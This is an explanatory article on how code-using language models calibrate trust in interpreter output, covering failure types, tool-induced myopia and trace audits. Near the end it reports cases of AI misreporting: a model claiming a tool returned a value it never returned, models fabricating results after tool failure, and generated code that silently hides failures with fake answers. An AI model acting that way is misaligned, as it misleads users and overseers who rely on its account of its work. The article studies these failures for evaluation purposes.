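# When language models should trust the results of code they run, and how to calibrate that trust

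## How a model reasons with a code interpreter, and the four ways a decision to trust can turn out

Many current large language models can run code while they work on a problem. They use a code interpreter, which runs the code, usually Python, in a sandbox and returns the printed output. A model with this tool often ends up with two answers to the same question, one from its written reasoning and one from the program. If the answers conflict, the model has to choose between them, and it should not favor either by default, because models make algebra mistakes and also write programs that compute the wrong thing. Calibrating a model's trust in the tool means getting it to rely on results that are probably right and question those that are probably wrong.

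*When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the problem. The task is to find the smallest distance *a* from the origin to a point on the curve y = x²/2 − 9, and report a². The model reached 18 by reasoning, but the code it wrote returned 17, and it answered 18.

The code was right, and a few lines of algebra confirm it. A point on the curve lies at a squared distance from the origin of

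x² + (x²/2 − 9)² = x⁴/4 − 8x² + 81.

With u = x², the squared distance becomes u²/4 − 8u + 81. Its slope, u/2 − 8, is zero at u = 16, where the squared distance is 64 − 128 + 81 = 17. So the nearest points are (4, −1) and (−4, −1), and their coordinates give the same squared distance, 16 + 1 = 17. The number 18 is the squared distance to the two points where the curve crosses the x-axis, which are slightly farther from the origin.

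So the model had the correct answer available to it and gave a different one. Knowing how the answer was available helps explain how that can happen.

### The loop

In tool-integrated reasoning, a model alternates between text, code and execution results before it answers. An execution result is the text the interpreter returns, and a trace is the record of one attempt, from the first line of reasoning to the final answer.

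*ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) describes a method for training models to use a code interpreter. The model writes some reasoning in ordinary language and then a block of Python. When it writes the marker that closes the block, the surrounding software pauses generation, extracts the code and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash cannot damage anything else. The software inserts whatever the sandbox returns directly after the code, and the model then reasons further, writes another block, or answers.

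With r for reasoning, c for code and o for output, the trace after k rounds is

s_k = r₁, c₁, o₁, …, r_k, c_k, o_k

and each round has two steps:

(r_k, c_k) = M(Q ⊕ s_{k−1})

o_k = I(c_k)

Here M is the model, Q is the question, I is the interpreter, and ⊕ means joining texts end to end. In the second equation, I takes only the code as input, not the question or the reasoning, so the interpreter cannot correct the model's misreading of the question.

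Builders' choices affect what the model gets to read. Li and colleagues pass error messages back so the model can try to repair its code, but they keep only the last line of each message. They also cap the number of runs per attempt, by default at one, because processors sit idle during every pause. Allowing one run instead of none increased the time per training step from 118 to 237 seconds. Past the cap, the software ignores further requests and the model has to finish in text. Commercial systems work in much the same way. When a Claude model runs a command with Anthropic's *code execution tool*, its output pauses until the command finishes. The model then receives a block with the printed output, any error messages and a return code, which is zero if the command succeeded.

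### When the program's output was the answer

In the first methods of this kind, the model could not accept or reject the result. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL* (program-aided language models), prompted a model with worked examples whose steps were lines of Python. After the model had finished writing a program for a new question, the interpreter ran it once, and the output was the answer. They noted that they could also have run the program piece by piece and fed the results back to the model, but they chose not to for simplicity.

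Models solved more problems when code did the arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the program-writing method solved 72.0%, compared with 65.6% for the same model reasoning in text. Gao and colleagues then made a harder version by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Text reasoning fell to 23.1%, while the programs still solved 61.2%. In 16 of 25 cases they inspected, the model's written reasoning was nearly identical for the small and large numbers, which suggests that it mostly understood the problems but got the arithmetic wrong.

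Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) did much the same in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, with one exception that points towards later systems. On a multiple-choice dataset called AQuA, a program might return 2.05, the hours until two trains meet, when the options are times of day. They therefore gave the output back to the model with the question, and the model picked the closest option. On the other datasets, the program's output was the final answer, so errors in the program carried over into it. When they examined 198 failures on questions about financial reports, 47% came from assigning wrong values to variables and 33% from wrong logic; another 15% had both faults. Python could not flag these errors because, as the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, an interpreter faithfully executes a wrong program.

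A system like this has no step at which it could reject a result, so it can neither ignore a correct one nor catch a wrong one. That choice appeared when *ToRA* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) and other work began to interleave reasoning with code, which lets the model decide the final answer after it sees the code's output. According to *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, PAL generates code once, whereas ToRA alternates between code and reasoning for as long as the problem requires. A more recent survey, *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), calls the older style "program-delegated" reasoning and the newer one "iterative code-grounded" reasoning.

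### Why the output has no special authority

Nothing in how a language model works makes it treat a computed number differently from one it wrote itself. A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before it writes each one, it assigns every possible next token a probability between 0 and 1, called the token probability. (Xu and colleagues later use these probabilities to score how confident a model is in its code, and steer the model accordingly.) Everything already in the context affects the probabilities. If the interpreter returned 17 but the model had derived 18 a few lines earlier, both answers become more likely. The model learns in training how much weight to give each.

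*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to use a code interpreter in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts. To make the examples, Feng, Huang and colleagues took written solutions to mathematics problems, replaced hand calculations with code and its output, and discarded the solutions whose final answer was wrong. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the attempts that score well more probable. The model had a live interpreter for this stage, and the reward was 1 if the final answer was correct and −1 if it was not. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 26.7% for the original model to 40.9% after the first stage and 67.0% after the second. Li and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning and went straight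 to reinforcement learning, with the same reward in their default setup.

The reward depends only on the final answer. A model that sets aside a correct result, reasons for another page and still reaches the right answer gets the same reward of 1 as a model that accepted the result at once. Both teams also mask the interpreter's output during training, so the model learns to write the text around the output but not to predict the output itself. Masking is sensible and keeps training stable, but it means that no part of the procedure directly teaches the model how much to trust the output. The model can learn this only indirectly, from which traces end in a correct answer.

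Instructions can also push the other way. The standard prompt for SimpleTIR, one of the models Xu and colleagues tested, describes the execution result as only auxiliary and lets the model choose to "believe or not believe it".

The weight that models give to interpreter output can vary widely. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that altered the numbers a code interpreter had printed and measured how often six models carried an altered number into the final answer. They did so 40.2% of the time when the number arrived as a tool result, and 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output. The two conditions also differed in tool access and in how the interaction ran, so the label "tool result" may not account for the whole gap. Still, the behavior looks much more like a habit that depends on the setting than a built-in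 rule, since a rule to believe the interpreter would have produced a rate near 100% in the first condition, and a rule to check everything would have produced a rate near zero.

### Four outcomes

Two facts settle how a decision to trust turns out: whether the execution result was right, and whether the model accepted it.

| | The model accepts the result | The model rejects the result |
|---|---|---|
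| **The result is right** | Warranted trust | Unwarranted doubt |
| **The result is wrong, or does not answer the question** | Unwarranted trust | Warranted doubt |

Li and colleagues give an example of warranted trust. A problem about balls numbered 1 to 12 asks which three other balls a certain person took. The model first reasoned that the answer was 2, 10 and 13, even though there is no ball 13. It then wrote code to check, got 3, 10 and 12, and switched to that answer, which was correct.

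The 17-versus-18 case is an example of unwarranted doubt. Xu and colleagues use the name "Tool Ignored" for cases like this, where the model set aside a correct result and gave a wrong final answer. These cases made up at least 15% of the errors for every model and problem set they audited. Unwarranted doubt also includes needlessly rerunning a correct calculation before accepting it, which wastes time and money but doesn't make the answer wrong.

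In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, every altered number that reached a final answer was a case of unwarranted trust. The same mistake can happen without tampering, as when a program reads the wrong figure from a table and the model copies the resulting number into its answer.

Warranted doubt is easiest when the result is visibly broken. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, the model had to evaluate a polynomial at −2, and its first program stopped with a type error. The model fixed the way it stored the values, ran the code again and got the correct answer, 325.4. When a program runs without an error, a wrong number looks like a right one, so the model needs some other reason to doubt it. Even a model that rejects a wrong result may not find the right one.

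The model chooses the column, by accepting or rejecting a result, without knowing which row it is in. A model that accepted everything, as PAL did by design, would never show unwarranted doubt but would pass on every faulty result. One that rejected everything would make the opposite errors and gain nothing from having an interpreter. Pushing a model towards acceptance therefore reduces unwarranted doubt but risks letting more faulty results through, unless the push depends on some sign of whether the particular result is right.

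The usual measure of success, pass@1, can hide this trade-off. It is the share of problems that a model gets right in a single attempt. Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so one run gives a noisy estimate, and researchers often average several. Feng and colleagues ran each AIME set 32 times, and Xu and colleagues used three random seeds. Pass@1 measures what users care about, but it can rise even when a model has become more likely to accept wrong results, if the model has also stopped ignoring correct ones and wrong results are rare enough in the test.

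### Calling the tool and believing it

Deciding whether to run code at all is separate from deciding whether to trust its result. According to Anthropic, Claude first evaluates whether running code would help. In *AdaTIR*, Fang and Sun (2026) trained models to stop calling the interpreter when they didn't need it. To avoid discouraging code where it was needed, they penalized tool calls only in attempts that reached the right answer, on problems that the model solved more than a fifth of the time. On GSM8K, their larger model made 0.02 calls per problem, compared with 0.83 when trained without the penalty, and its accuracy was slightly higher (92.8% against 91.0%).

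Avoiding needless calls leaves the model with fewer results to judge, but doesn't make it better at judging the rest. Trust calibration begins once a result has come back. In the 17-versus-18 case, the model was right to run code, and the code found the minimum, but the model made a mistake after the result came back.

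## What an execution result vouches for, and how it can be wrong

An execution result shows what a program printed when it ran. Whether that value answers the question depends on the program, which the model wrote. Wrong results therefore come mostly from the code and very rarely from the interpreter.

### Three conditions for a right output

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) say in *Tools Fail* that a tool's output will be right if the input is right, the context is correct and sufficient, and the tool works. They allow some imperfection in each condition, because the output only needs to be accurate enough for the task. If a question asks for a whole number of centimeters, an error in the sixth decimal place rarely matters.

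For a code interpreter, the input is the code. The context is whatever the code relies on but does not contain, such as a data file or a variable that an earlier block defined. The tool is Python with its libraries.

Some tools, such as a robot's object detector, can fail because of the input, the context, or the tool itself. The detector can mistake a tomato for an apple even in a clear picture, which is a fault in the tool. Sun and colleagues attribute most errors of deterministic tools to the input, and in their catalog of failures they mark context and tool errors as not applicable to code interpreters. To study how models react to wrong arithmetic, they had to corrupt a calculator's output themselves.

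Their catalog slightly understates context as a source of error, since some interpreters keep variables between blocks and a leftover value can spoil a later run. It is close to right about the tool. Python libraries do have bugs, but a model that suspects one whenever a number surprises it will nearly always be wrong. Some evidence comes from a similar kind of tool. *Draw2Think* (2026) describes a system in which a model constructs figures in the geometry program GeoGebra. About 95% of the calls succeeded. The model caused about 62% of the failures, for instance by referring to a line segment it had never created, and runtime errors in the engine caused about 1%. Those figures cover only failures that the software detected, so they can't rule out wrong answers from calls that seemed to succeed.

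### How the code goes wrong

In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had three models write programs for 100 combinatorial problems, such as routing and scheduling, and ran the programs on 4,577 instances. In one condition, the program only had to describe the problem to OR-Tools, an established solver, which then searched for a solution. Wang and colleagues treat the solver as sound, so when a checker rejects its solution, the program must have described the wrong problem.

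In an analysis of 750 rejected solutions, 38% were rejected because the program left out one or two of the stated conditions. Another 36% were rejected because the output did not follow the checker's conventions, such as how to mark someone as unmatched. In 16%, the model had mistaken the problem for a more familiar one, and in 10% it had misread special values in the data.

In one problem, a buyer travels between markets and may skip any city where there is nothing to buy. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both wrote code that requires the buyer to visit every city, as in the better-known traveling salesman problem, so the solver worked on the wrong problem. In another problem, a 0 in the data meant that a move was free, but GPT-5.3-Codex's code treated it as a missing road.

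The same kind of fault is easy to make in smaller programs written to solve mathematics problems. A car drives out at 30 km/h and returns along the same road at 60 km/h. A program that averages the two speeds prints 45, which is the correct average of 30 and 60, but the car's average speed is 40 km/h because it spends twice as long driving at the slower speed.

A search can also test too few values. For the curve in the 17-versus-18 problem, a program that tries the whole numbers from −3 to 3 for x prints 29.25 as the smallest squared distance to the origin. If the range runs to 10, the program prints 17, which is correct only because the nearest points happen to have whole-number coordinates. With a slightly different curve, the same program would print a wrong minimum that looked just as convincing.

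Rounding errors also usually start in the code, though they look like faults in the tool. In Python, `int(0.29 * 100)` returns 28 instead of 29. The computer stores 0.29 as a binary approximation, the product comes out just below 29, and `int` drops the fraction. Python is following the rules of floating-point arithmetic, but the problem needed exact numbers, so the code should have used Python's fractions or integers.

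Stale variables are the main way context fails. Suppose the model sets `n = 5` to test a function, then rewrites the function for the real problem, where `n` should be 50, but doesn't update `n`. If the interpreter has kept the old value, the new code runs without an error and returns the answer for 5.

Finally, the output may reach the model incomplete. Software that caps the length of outputs can cut a list of 300 solutions to 100, and a model that counts them will get the wrong total. Empty output is ambiguous. A loop meant to print each solution it finds will print nothing if no solution exists, but also if it covers the wrong range or if the code stores the solutions without printing them.

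### Loud and silent errors

A loud error comes with a message, like the type error in Li and colleagues' polynomial example, while a silent error produces wrong output that looks normal.

Silent errors can be far more common. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had models translate word problems into formal specifications for solvers. Of 1,495 failures on the first attempt, 1,230 (82.3%) ran cleanly but were wrong. The share was 88.0% for logic problems, 39.1% for constraint problems and 100% for planning problems (187 failures). Faulty benchmark questions caused 116 of the planning failures, but the overall share is still about 81% without them. The exact figures may not carry over from solver specifications to Python scripts.

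Error messages help only with programs that fail to run. When Vaccarino and colleagues repaired only the specifications that had failed to execute, accuracy on constraint problems rose by 10.7 percentage points, but accuracy on logic and planning problems did not change. Nearly all the wrong specifications in those two areas already ran, so they produced no error messages.

In another condition, Wang and colleagues had models write the whole search in plain Python. Depending on the model, between 14% and 39% of the solutions returned in the required format were wrong. There is a similar gap in software engineering between returning an answer and returning a correct one. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran coding agents repeatedly on 50 tasks. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but only 44% of its runs passed the tests.

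A program can also hide a failure by returning a wrong answer instead of an error. For a puzzle about packing small squares into a large one, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote code that gave up on large instances and returned every square at position (0, 0). The output was in a valid format, but the answer was wrong because the squares all overlapped in one corner. DeepSeek-V3.2 added a similar fallback to another program, with a code comment to "hope for the best".

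The software around the model can also hide a failed computation. *Bengali Hallucination Detection with Retrieval and Programs* (2026) describes a system in which 49 of 204 program runs left error markers. In one case, the algebra library SymPy could not decide an inequality and raised a type error. With no verdict from the program, the system returned its default, "faithful". The correct label was not public, so the default may have been right by luck, but anyone who saw only the verdict would not have known that the computation had failed. A builder can avoid this by reporting every failure to the model and telling it not to write code that hides errors or returns a made-up answer when a computation fails.

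### Correct code that misleads

Code can be free of errors and still mislead, if the model concludes more from the output than the output supports. Suppose the question is how many regions appear inside a circle when ten points on its edge are all joined by straight lines, with no three lines crossing at one point. The model writes a program that counts the regions for small numbers of points and gets

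1, 2, 4, 8, 16

for one to five points. It sees the doubling, extends it to ten points and answers 2⁹ = 512.

The correct answer is 256. Each line adds one region, and so does each crossing. There is one line for every pair of points and one crossing for every group of four, so n points give

1 + C(n, 2) + C(n, 4)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For six points that is 1 + 15 + 15 = 31, one short of the expected 32. For ten it is 1 + 45 + 210 = 256.

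If the program is right, its output establishes the first five counts but not the sixth, because the doubling rule was the model's guess and the program never tested it. Running the same program for ten points would test it. Checking more cases can't prove a claim about every n, though, and a pattern can hold for a very long time before it breaks. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, up to any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The first exception is at 906,150,257, so a program that checked the first hundred million limits would have found none.

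Some researchers build this caution into their tests. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gives models 492 open conjectures about integer sequences and accepts only a machine-checked proof or disproof. Adamczewski contrasts this with HorizonMath, a benchmark that accepts a formula if it matches a numerical value to high precision. HorizonMath's makers regard such formulas as conjectures until someone proves them.

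A short argument can sometimes turn a search into a proof. One problem asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a script that tried all the splits for starting numbers n up to some bound. The script found solutions at n = 1, 2 and 6, and the model concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". That is correct, but the search alone could not prove it because it did not check values of n above the bound.

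The missing argument takes three lines. The largest possible single product is (n + 4)(n + 5). The smallest possible sum of the other two is n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2). A solution therefore needs

2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20,

which simplifies to (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0, so n can be at most 6. With that bound, a script that checks n = 1 to 6 settles the question completely. The same output justifies a much stronger conclusion once the model has shown that the search covered every possibility.

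### Tool-Induced Myopia

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025), the source of the Gemini trace, studies this habit systematically and calls it Tool-Induced Myopia. A model with this habit narrows its reasoning to what its tool can compute and substitutes the tool's output for the argument. Using code for a calculation within a full derivation doesn't count. The definition also assumes that the code runs correctly, so it excludes the coding faults above.

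One study used GPT-5 to select 1,679 competition problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 40 problems, and both agreed with 76.2% of GPT-5's selections in it. The study then tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each with and without a code interpreter, on 1,000 of the selected problems.

Besides final answers, they measured the reasoning in three ways, using only problems that the models had answered correctly. GPT-5 counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing. It also compared each model's two solutions to a problem and picked the one with fewer errors. A separate model, trained to grade mathematical steps, scored the solutions step by step. The averages across the seven models were:

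| Measure | Without interpreter | With interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Reference steps missing | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Head-to-head comparisons won | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Step-by-step score | 76.7% | 71.1% |

So the interpreter helped models reach the right answer but made their written reasoning somewhat worse. The change in accuracy varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 45.1% to 64.4%, while GPT-4.1-mini fell from 30.0% to 28.7%. Newer models also benefit from tools. In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, Snopov and Magai (2026) gave 15 systems access to the algebra software SageMath on 133 research-level problems. All 15 improved, by 9.7 points on average, though the experiment scored only their answers and not their reasoning.

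Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also found that models using the interpreter made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more unjustified leaps and unsupported assumptions. In one trace, Claude Opus 4 needed a formula that holds for every n. It explored small cases with code, noticed that 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n matched the results for n = 2, 3 and 4, and set out to verify the pattern. The formula is correct, but three matching cases are weak evidence for it. The formula (n − 2)² also gives 0, 1 and 4 for those cases, but at n = 5 it gives 9, while the correct formula gives 11.

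For most models, reasoning got worse as the number of tool calls rose. Solutions with more calls lost more comparisons to the version without tools, left out more reference steps and received lower step scores. This correlation doesn't show that the calls harm the reasoning, because harder problems probably lead to more calls and also leave more room for gaps.

Two of the researchers also read 70 solutions that the automatic measures had marked as suspicious, ten from each model, and found Tool-Induced Myopia in 54.3% of them. This shows that the measures detect something real, but not that half of all solutions have the problem.

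The results should be read cautiously for other reasons too. Three of the four measures rely on a model's judgment, and GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models being evaluated. A valid solution that takes a different route from the reference solution will seem to be missing steps. The step grader gave GPT-4.1-mini 93.0% and the much stronger GPT-5 57.5%, a gap that reflects the grader more than the two models. For o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models whose accuracy improved most, the version with the interpreter won more of the head-to-head comparisons (58.6% for Claude). The average drop in reasoning quality is therefore small and not universal. The individual traces are more persuasive because they show exactly where the program's output has replaced an argument.

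On average, someone who needs only a final answer is better off with the interpreter. But anyone who needs a proof, or a reason to believe that the answer holds beyond the cases the program tried, also has to look at the reasoning.

### Doubting the computation and doubting the code

A model may doubt an execution result because it suspects that the interpreter did not do what the code says, or that the code does not do what the question asks. The first suspicion is rarely warranted, but the second often is, as the 14% to 39% rate of wrong solutions in Wang and colleagues' Python condition suggests.

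The two doubts call for different checks. Redoing the arithmetic by hand addresses the first, but it is less reliable than the calculation it replaces. In the 17-versus-18 case from Xu and colleagues, a sensible check for the second was whether the code used the right curve and minimized the squared distance. If it did both, the model had good reason to drop its own answer of 18.

The model learns almost nothing from running the same code again, and writing a fresh program may not help much either. Vaccarino and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three separate specifications for each of 500 logic problems. The three disagreed on only 7 problems, but the model typically got more than a fifth of the 500 wrong, so it was usually repeating the same mistake. Different models can also share a mistake, as did the two that sent the buyer through every city.

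Comparing the code with something outside it works better. The model can run the program on a small case with a known answer, widen the search, or switch to exact arithmetic. A fixed rule can make some comparisons without a model, such as checking whether a planning specification declares as many objects as the question mentions.

A general instruction to look for mistakes is much less useful. When Vaccarino and colleagues asked models to review their own logic specifications, the models found fault with all of the wrong ones and 90.6% of the right ones. Across all the problem types, the resulting rewrites broke 11.8% of the specifications that had been right, and broke more than they fixed. When fixed checks replaced the open-ended review, and a rewrite was kept only if it reduced the number of problems found, rewrites broke 1.3% of the right specifications. Even these checks can miss an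 omitted condition when the specification still runs cleanly, and omitted conditions were the most common fault in Wang and colleagues' audit.

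## Testing for unwarranted doubt: auditing traces for correct results that were ignored

When a model rejects a correct execution result, its trace shows the interpreter's output followed by a final answer that contradicts it. An audit counts how often this happens across many traces. Because the audit doesn't alter the results, it captures the model's doubts about both correct and incorrect code that the model wrote itself.

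Xu and colleagues print an example of what an auditor is looking for, a trace in which the model rejects a correct result. The model was asked how many sides a convex polygon has if all but one of its interior angles add up to 1070°. The angles of an n-sided polygon add up to 180(n − 2) degrees, and the missing angle has to be between 0° and 180°. With eight sides the total is 1080°, which leaves 10° for the missing angle. The model's program tried each n in turn and returned 8. The model then suspected an error, rechecked the problem, and noted that an angle of 10° was valid, but it still answered 12, which would make the missing angle 730°.

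### Running an audit

The procedure has four steps:

1. Save complete traces for a set of problems with known answers. Keep the attempts that ended correctly as well as the failures, along with the interpreter's own log of what it returned.
2. Find the conflicts. Compare each execution result with any answer the model had reached before the run, and with any different answer it derived afterwards. A script can compare plain numbers, but recognizing that 1/√2 equals √2/2 takes algebra software or a language model.
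3. Compare both sides of each conflict with the reference answer to see which was right.
4. Check which side the final answer follows, and count the cases.

The counts go into a version of the earlier two-by-two table that covers only conflicts:

| | The model follows the code | The model follows its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **The code is right** | A | B |
| **The code is wrong** | C | D |

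The rate of unwarranted doubt is B/(A + B), the share of correct results that the model rejected. The rate of unwarranted trust is C/(C + D), the share of wrong results that it accepted. Each denominator is a row total, and dividing B by the number of conflicts or the number of errors would not measure how often the model rejects correct results.

When the execution result and the model's conflicting answer are both wrong, the model was right to reject the result but still gave a wrong answer, so these cases deserve a separate count within D. Some execution results are intermediate values, such as a side length in a problem about area. The reference answer can't show whether those values are right, so someone has to recompute them.

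The table also omits every case where the model had no competing answer. If the model made the same mistake in its reasoning and its code, the two agree and the error does not appear in the table. An audit of conflicts is therefore better at finding unwarranted doubt than unwarranted trust.

The successful attempts also show how much needless rechecking costs. To measure it, count the extra runs and tokens after the first correct result.

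### What Xu and colleagues found

Xu and colleagues audited more than 32,000 cases. They report results for four models, all of which started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, so the rates could be quite different for today's leading systems. A language model labeled each case using the question, the reference answer, a reference solution, and the audited model's full response and final answer.

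Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers contained a conflict, and in more than half of those conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. A second analysis covered wrong answers on four sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. As noted earlier, Tool Ignored cases made up at least 15% of errors for every model and problem set. One of the four models, SimpleTIR, has a prompt that lets it disbelieve execution results, which may explain some of its doubt.

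The labeling model also looked for conflicts in correct answers. Xu and colleagues plot how often it found them but state a range only for wrong answers. The rate for correct answers is important to anyone using a conflict as a warning sign.

Suppose a model gets 55% of its answers right, and half of its wrong answers contain a conflict. If only a tenth of its right answers do, then 1,000 attempts produce 225 wrong answers with a conflict and 55 right ones. An answer with a conflict is therefore wrong about 80% of the time, and stopping to investigate is worthwhile. But if half of the right answers also contain a conflict, an answer with a conflict is wrong 45% of the time, the same as any other answer, so the builder can't use conflicts to predict which answers are wrong.

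### Why errors alone can mislead

Xu and colleagues conclude that models tend to rely on their own reasoning when it conflicts with the tool's output. Their figure, "more than half", comes only from wrong answers, so it may misrepresent what a model usually does.

Imagine 100 conflicts in which exactly one side is right. The code is right in 70 and the reasoning in 30. The model follows the code in 60 of the 70 and in 10 of the 30:

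| | Follows the code | Follows its own reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The code is right** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| **The reasoning is right** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

This model followed the code 70 times out of 100. It made 20 errors, ten by rejecting correct code in favor of its own reasoning and ten by accepting wrong code. Someone who saw only the errors would think that the model trusts itself as readily as it trusts the code.

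The model rejected 10 of 70 correct results (14%) and accepted 10 of 30 wrong ones (33%). These row rates show that unwarranted trust is its bigger weakness, even though it made both kinds of error equally often.

The same arithmetic works for any model. Let p be the share of conflicts in which the code is right, d the rate of unwarranted doubt and t the rate of unwarranted trust. The share of errors that side with the model's own reasoning is

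pd / (pd + (1 − p)t).

If d and t are equal, the model is no more prone to one mistake than the other, and the formula reduces to p. Such a model would side with itself in 70% of its errors if the code were right in 70% of conflicts. So a figure above one half is what one should expect whenever the code is usually right, and it doesn't require any preference for the model's own reasoning. (Conflicts in which both sides are wrong complicate the formula, but they don't remove the problem.)

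The audit shows that ignoring correct results is a common way for these models to fail. To tell whether they favor their own reasoning in general, we would also need to examine the conflicts they resolved correctly.

### How much accuracy is at stake

A share of errors sounds larger than it is, because it applies only to the problems that the model gets wrong. If a model has accuracy a and a share s of its errors are Tool Ignored cases, then fixing all of those cases adds at most

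(1 − a) × s.

At 55% accuracy and a 15% share, that is 0.45 × 0.15 = 0.0675, or 6.75 percentage points. The 55% is close to the average accuracy that Xu and colleagues report for their 7B models before any steering. The limit varies with the difficulty of the problems, as the baseline accuracies of one of those models, ToRL-7B, show:

| Problem set | Accuracy | Most that fixing a 15% share can add |
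|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.2% | 2.7 points |
| OlympiadBench | 49.9% | 7.5 points |
| Minerva Math | 33.5% | 10.0 points |

Since 15% is the lowest share in the audit, some models have more to gain. At 55% accuracy, a model with a 25% share could gain up to 11.25 points.

The limit assumes that the model starts accepting every correct result it used to ignore and makes no new errors. In practice, the model will also accept some wrong results, which reduces the gain. But the limit covers only Tool Ignored cases, so a method that also gets the model to fix faulty code could exceed it.

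### What the labels actually count

Xu and colleagues' definition of Tool Ignored requires a conflict between the model's reasoning and the code's result, but the prompt they publish for detecting such cases doesn't include this condition. The labeling model outputs 2 if the response contains no Python code, 1 if the code returned a correct result, and 0 otherwise.

That test can also pick up other kinds of failure when it is applied to wrong answers. The code might print 0.333333, and the model might accept it and answer 0.33 when the reference is 1/3. The question might ask for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, and the model might add them incorrectly after the code finds the right fraction. Or the model might follow an incorrect second program after a correct first one. The model did not replace a correct result with its own reasoning in any of these cases, so telling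 it to trust the tool might not help.

A separate prompt does detect conflicts and record which side the model followed, but not which side was right. Combining the two labels would come closer to the definition. Xu and colleagues may have done this, but they don't describe it. The labels can also be checked against each other. Under the strict definition, every Tool Ignored case is also a conflict in which the model followed its own reasoning, so the share of Tool Ignored cases can't be larger than the share of such conflicts. If it is, the labels are measuring something else.

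Labeling mistakes can also inflate a rate of this size. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 wrong answers are truly Tool Ignored cases. A labeling model that finds 90 of them but also mislabels 8% of the other 900 as Tool Ignored will report 162 cases, a rate of about 16% instead of the true 10%. Xu and colleagues don't name their labeling model or report any comparison with human labels, so the size of this error is unknown.

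Other researchers have measured how well such labels agree, often using kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) had a fixed rule and two language models label how 19 models used lookup tools, such as a stock-price service. Kappa was 0.78 for whether a model had skipped the tool, but only 0.53 for whether it had ignored the result. It is easier to see that a call is missing than to decide whether an answer used the result.

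The wording of the prompt matters too. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, compared 17 combinations of prompt and labeling model with human labels and got kappas from 0.21 to 0.72. The human labels were sometimes wrong too. Three annotators agreed closely (0.88) but disagreed with a rule-based checker on 18 traces. When Gurram compared those traces with the correct tool outputs, the checker was right on 16 and the annotators on none, with two unclear.

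The annotators had worked from reference texts that described each task without giving its answer. Xu and colleagues' audit avoids that fault because mathematics problem sets have reference answers. But people who all lack the same information can agree with each other and still be wrong.

An auditor can reduce these problems by having the labeling model only copy out the audited model's answer before the run, the value the interpreter returned and the final answer. A script can then compare the three with the reference and apply the definition the same way every time. Checking a sample by hand will show how often the labeling model makes copying errors.

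### When the model reports a result the tool never returned

The two-by-two table covers only cases where the model accepts the tool's result or openly sets it aside. Sometimes the model does neither and reports a value as the tool's output when the tool never produced it.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a case in which testers gave the model a math problem whose answer was 491 and a tool that returned 492. The model claimed that the tool had returned 491. Its answer was correct, and it was right to doubt the tool, so a test that scored only final answers would count this as a success. But a user who relied on the model's claim would wrongly think that the tool had confirmed the answer.

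Anthropic's researchers traced which internal signals had led the model to write 491. The tool's output pushed it towards 492, but the model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and that earlier result had more influence on its answer. The researchers found no sign that the model had intended to deceive, though internal signals associated with deception became active after it wrote 491.

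The same competition could plausibly produce a Tool Ignored case, in which the model gives the wrong answer it worked out early even though the tool returned the right one. That would fit the 17-versus-18 example, where the model had reached 18 before it ran any code. But nobody has traced that model's internal signals, so this explanation is a guess.

Soni counted ignored results and invented details separately. In 750 tasks that required a tool, the tool returned a value that differed from the one a model was likely to remember. Depending on the model, between 0.67% and 30.43% of responses ignored the result, and between 0.13% and 2.42% added details that the tool had not returned. Llama-3.1-8B, a small, older model, ignored results most often. It skipped the tool in about a fifth of the tasks, so it ignored about 38% of the results it received.

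The low rates for invented output don't prove that misreporting is rare. Soni's rule labels a response "ignored" when the returned value is missing from the answer, so a case like the 491 one would probably be counted as ignored rather than invented. The auditor has to check separately whether the model said where its number came from.

Models also invent results when a tool returns nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked for facts that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made the tool fail every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a dishonest response in 14.1% of 688 cases. In nearly all of these, it presented a value without warning, either an invented one or the tool's unusable output, such as "#Zx!!" as a bank balance. In the rest, it gave a false reason for not answering.

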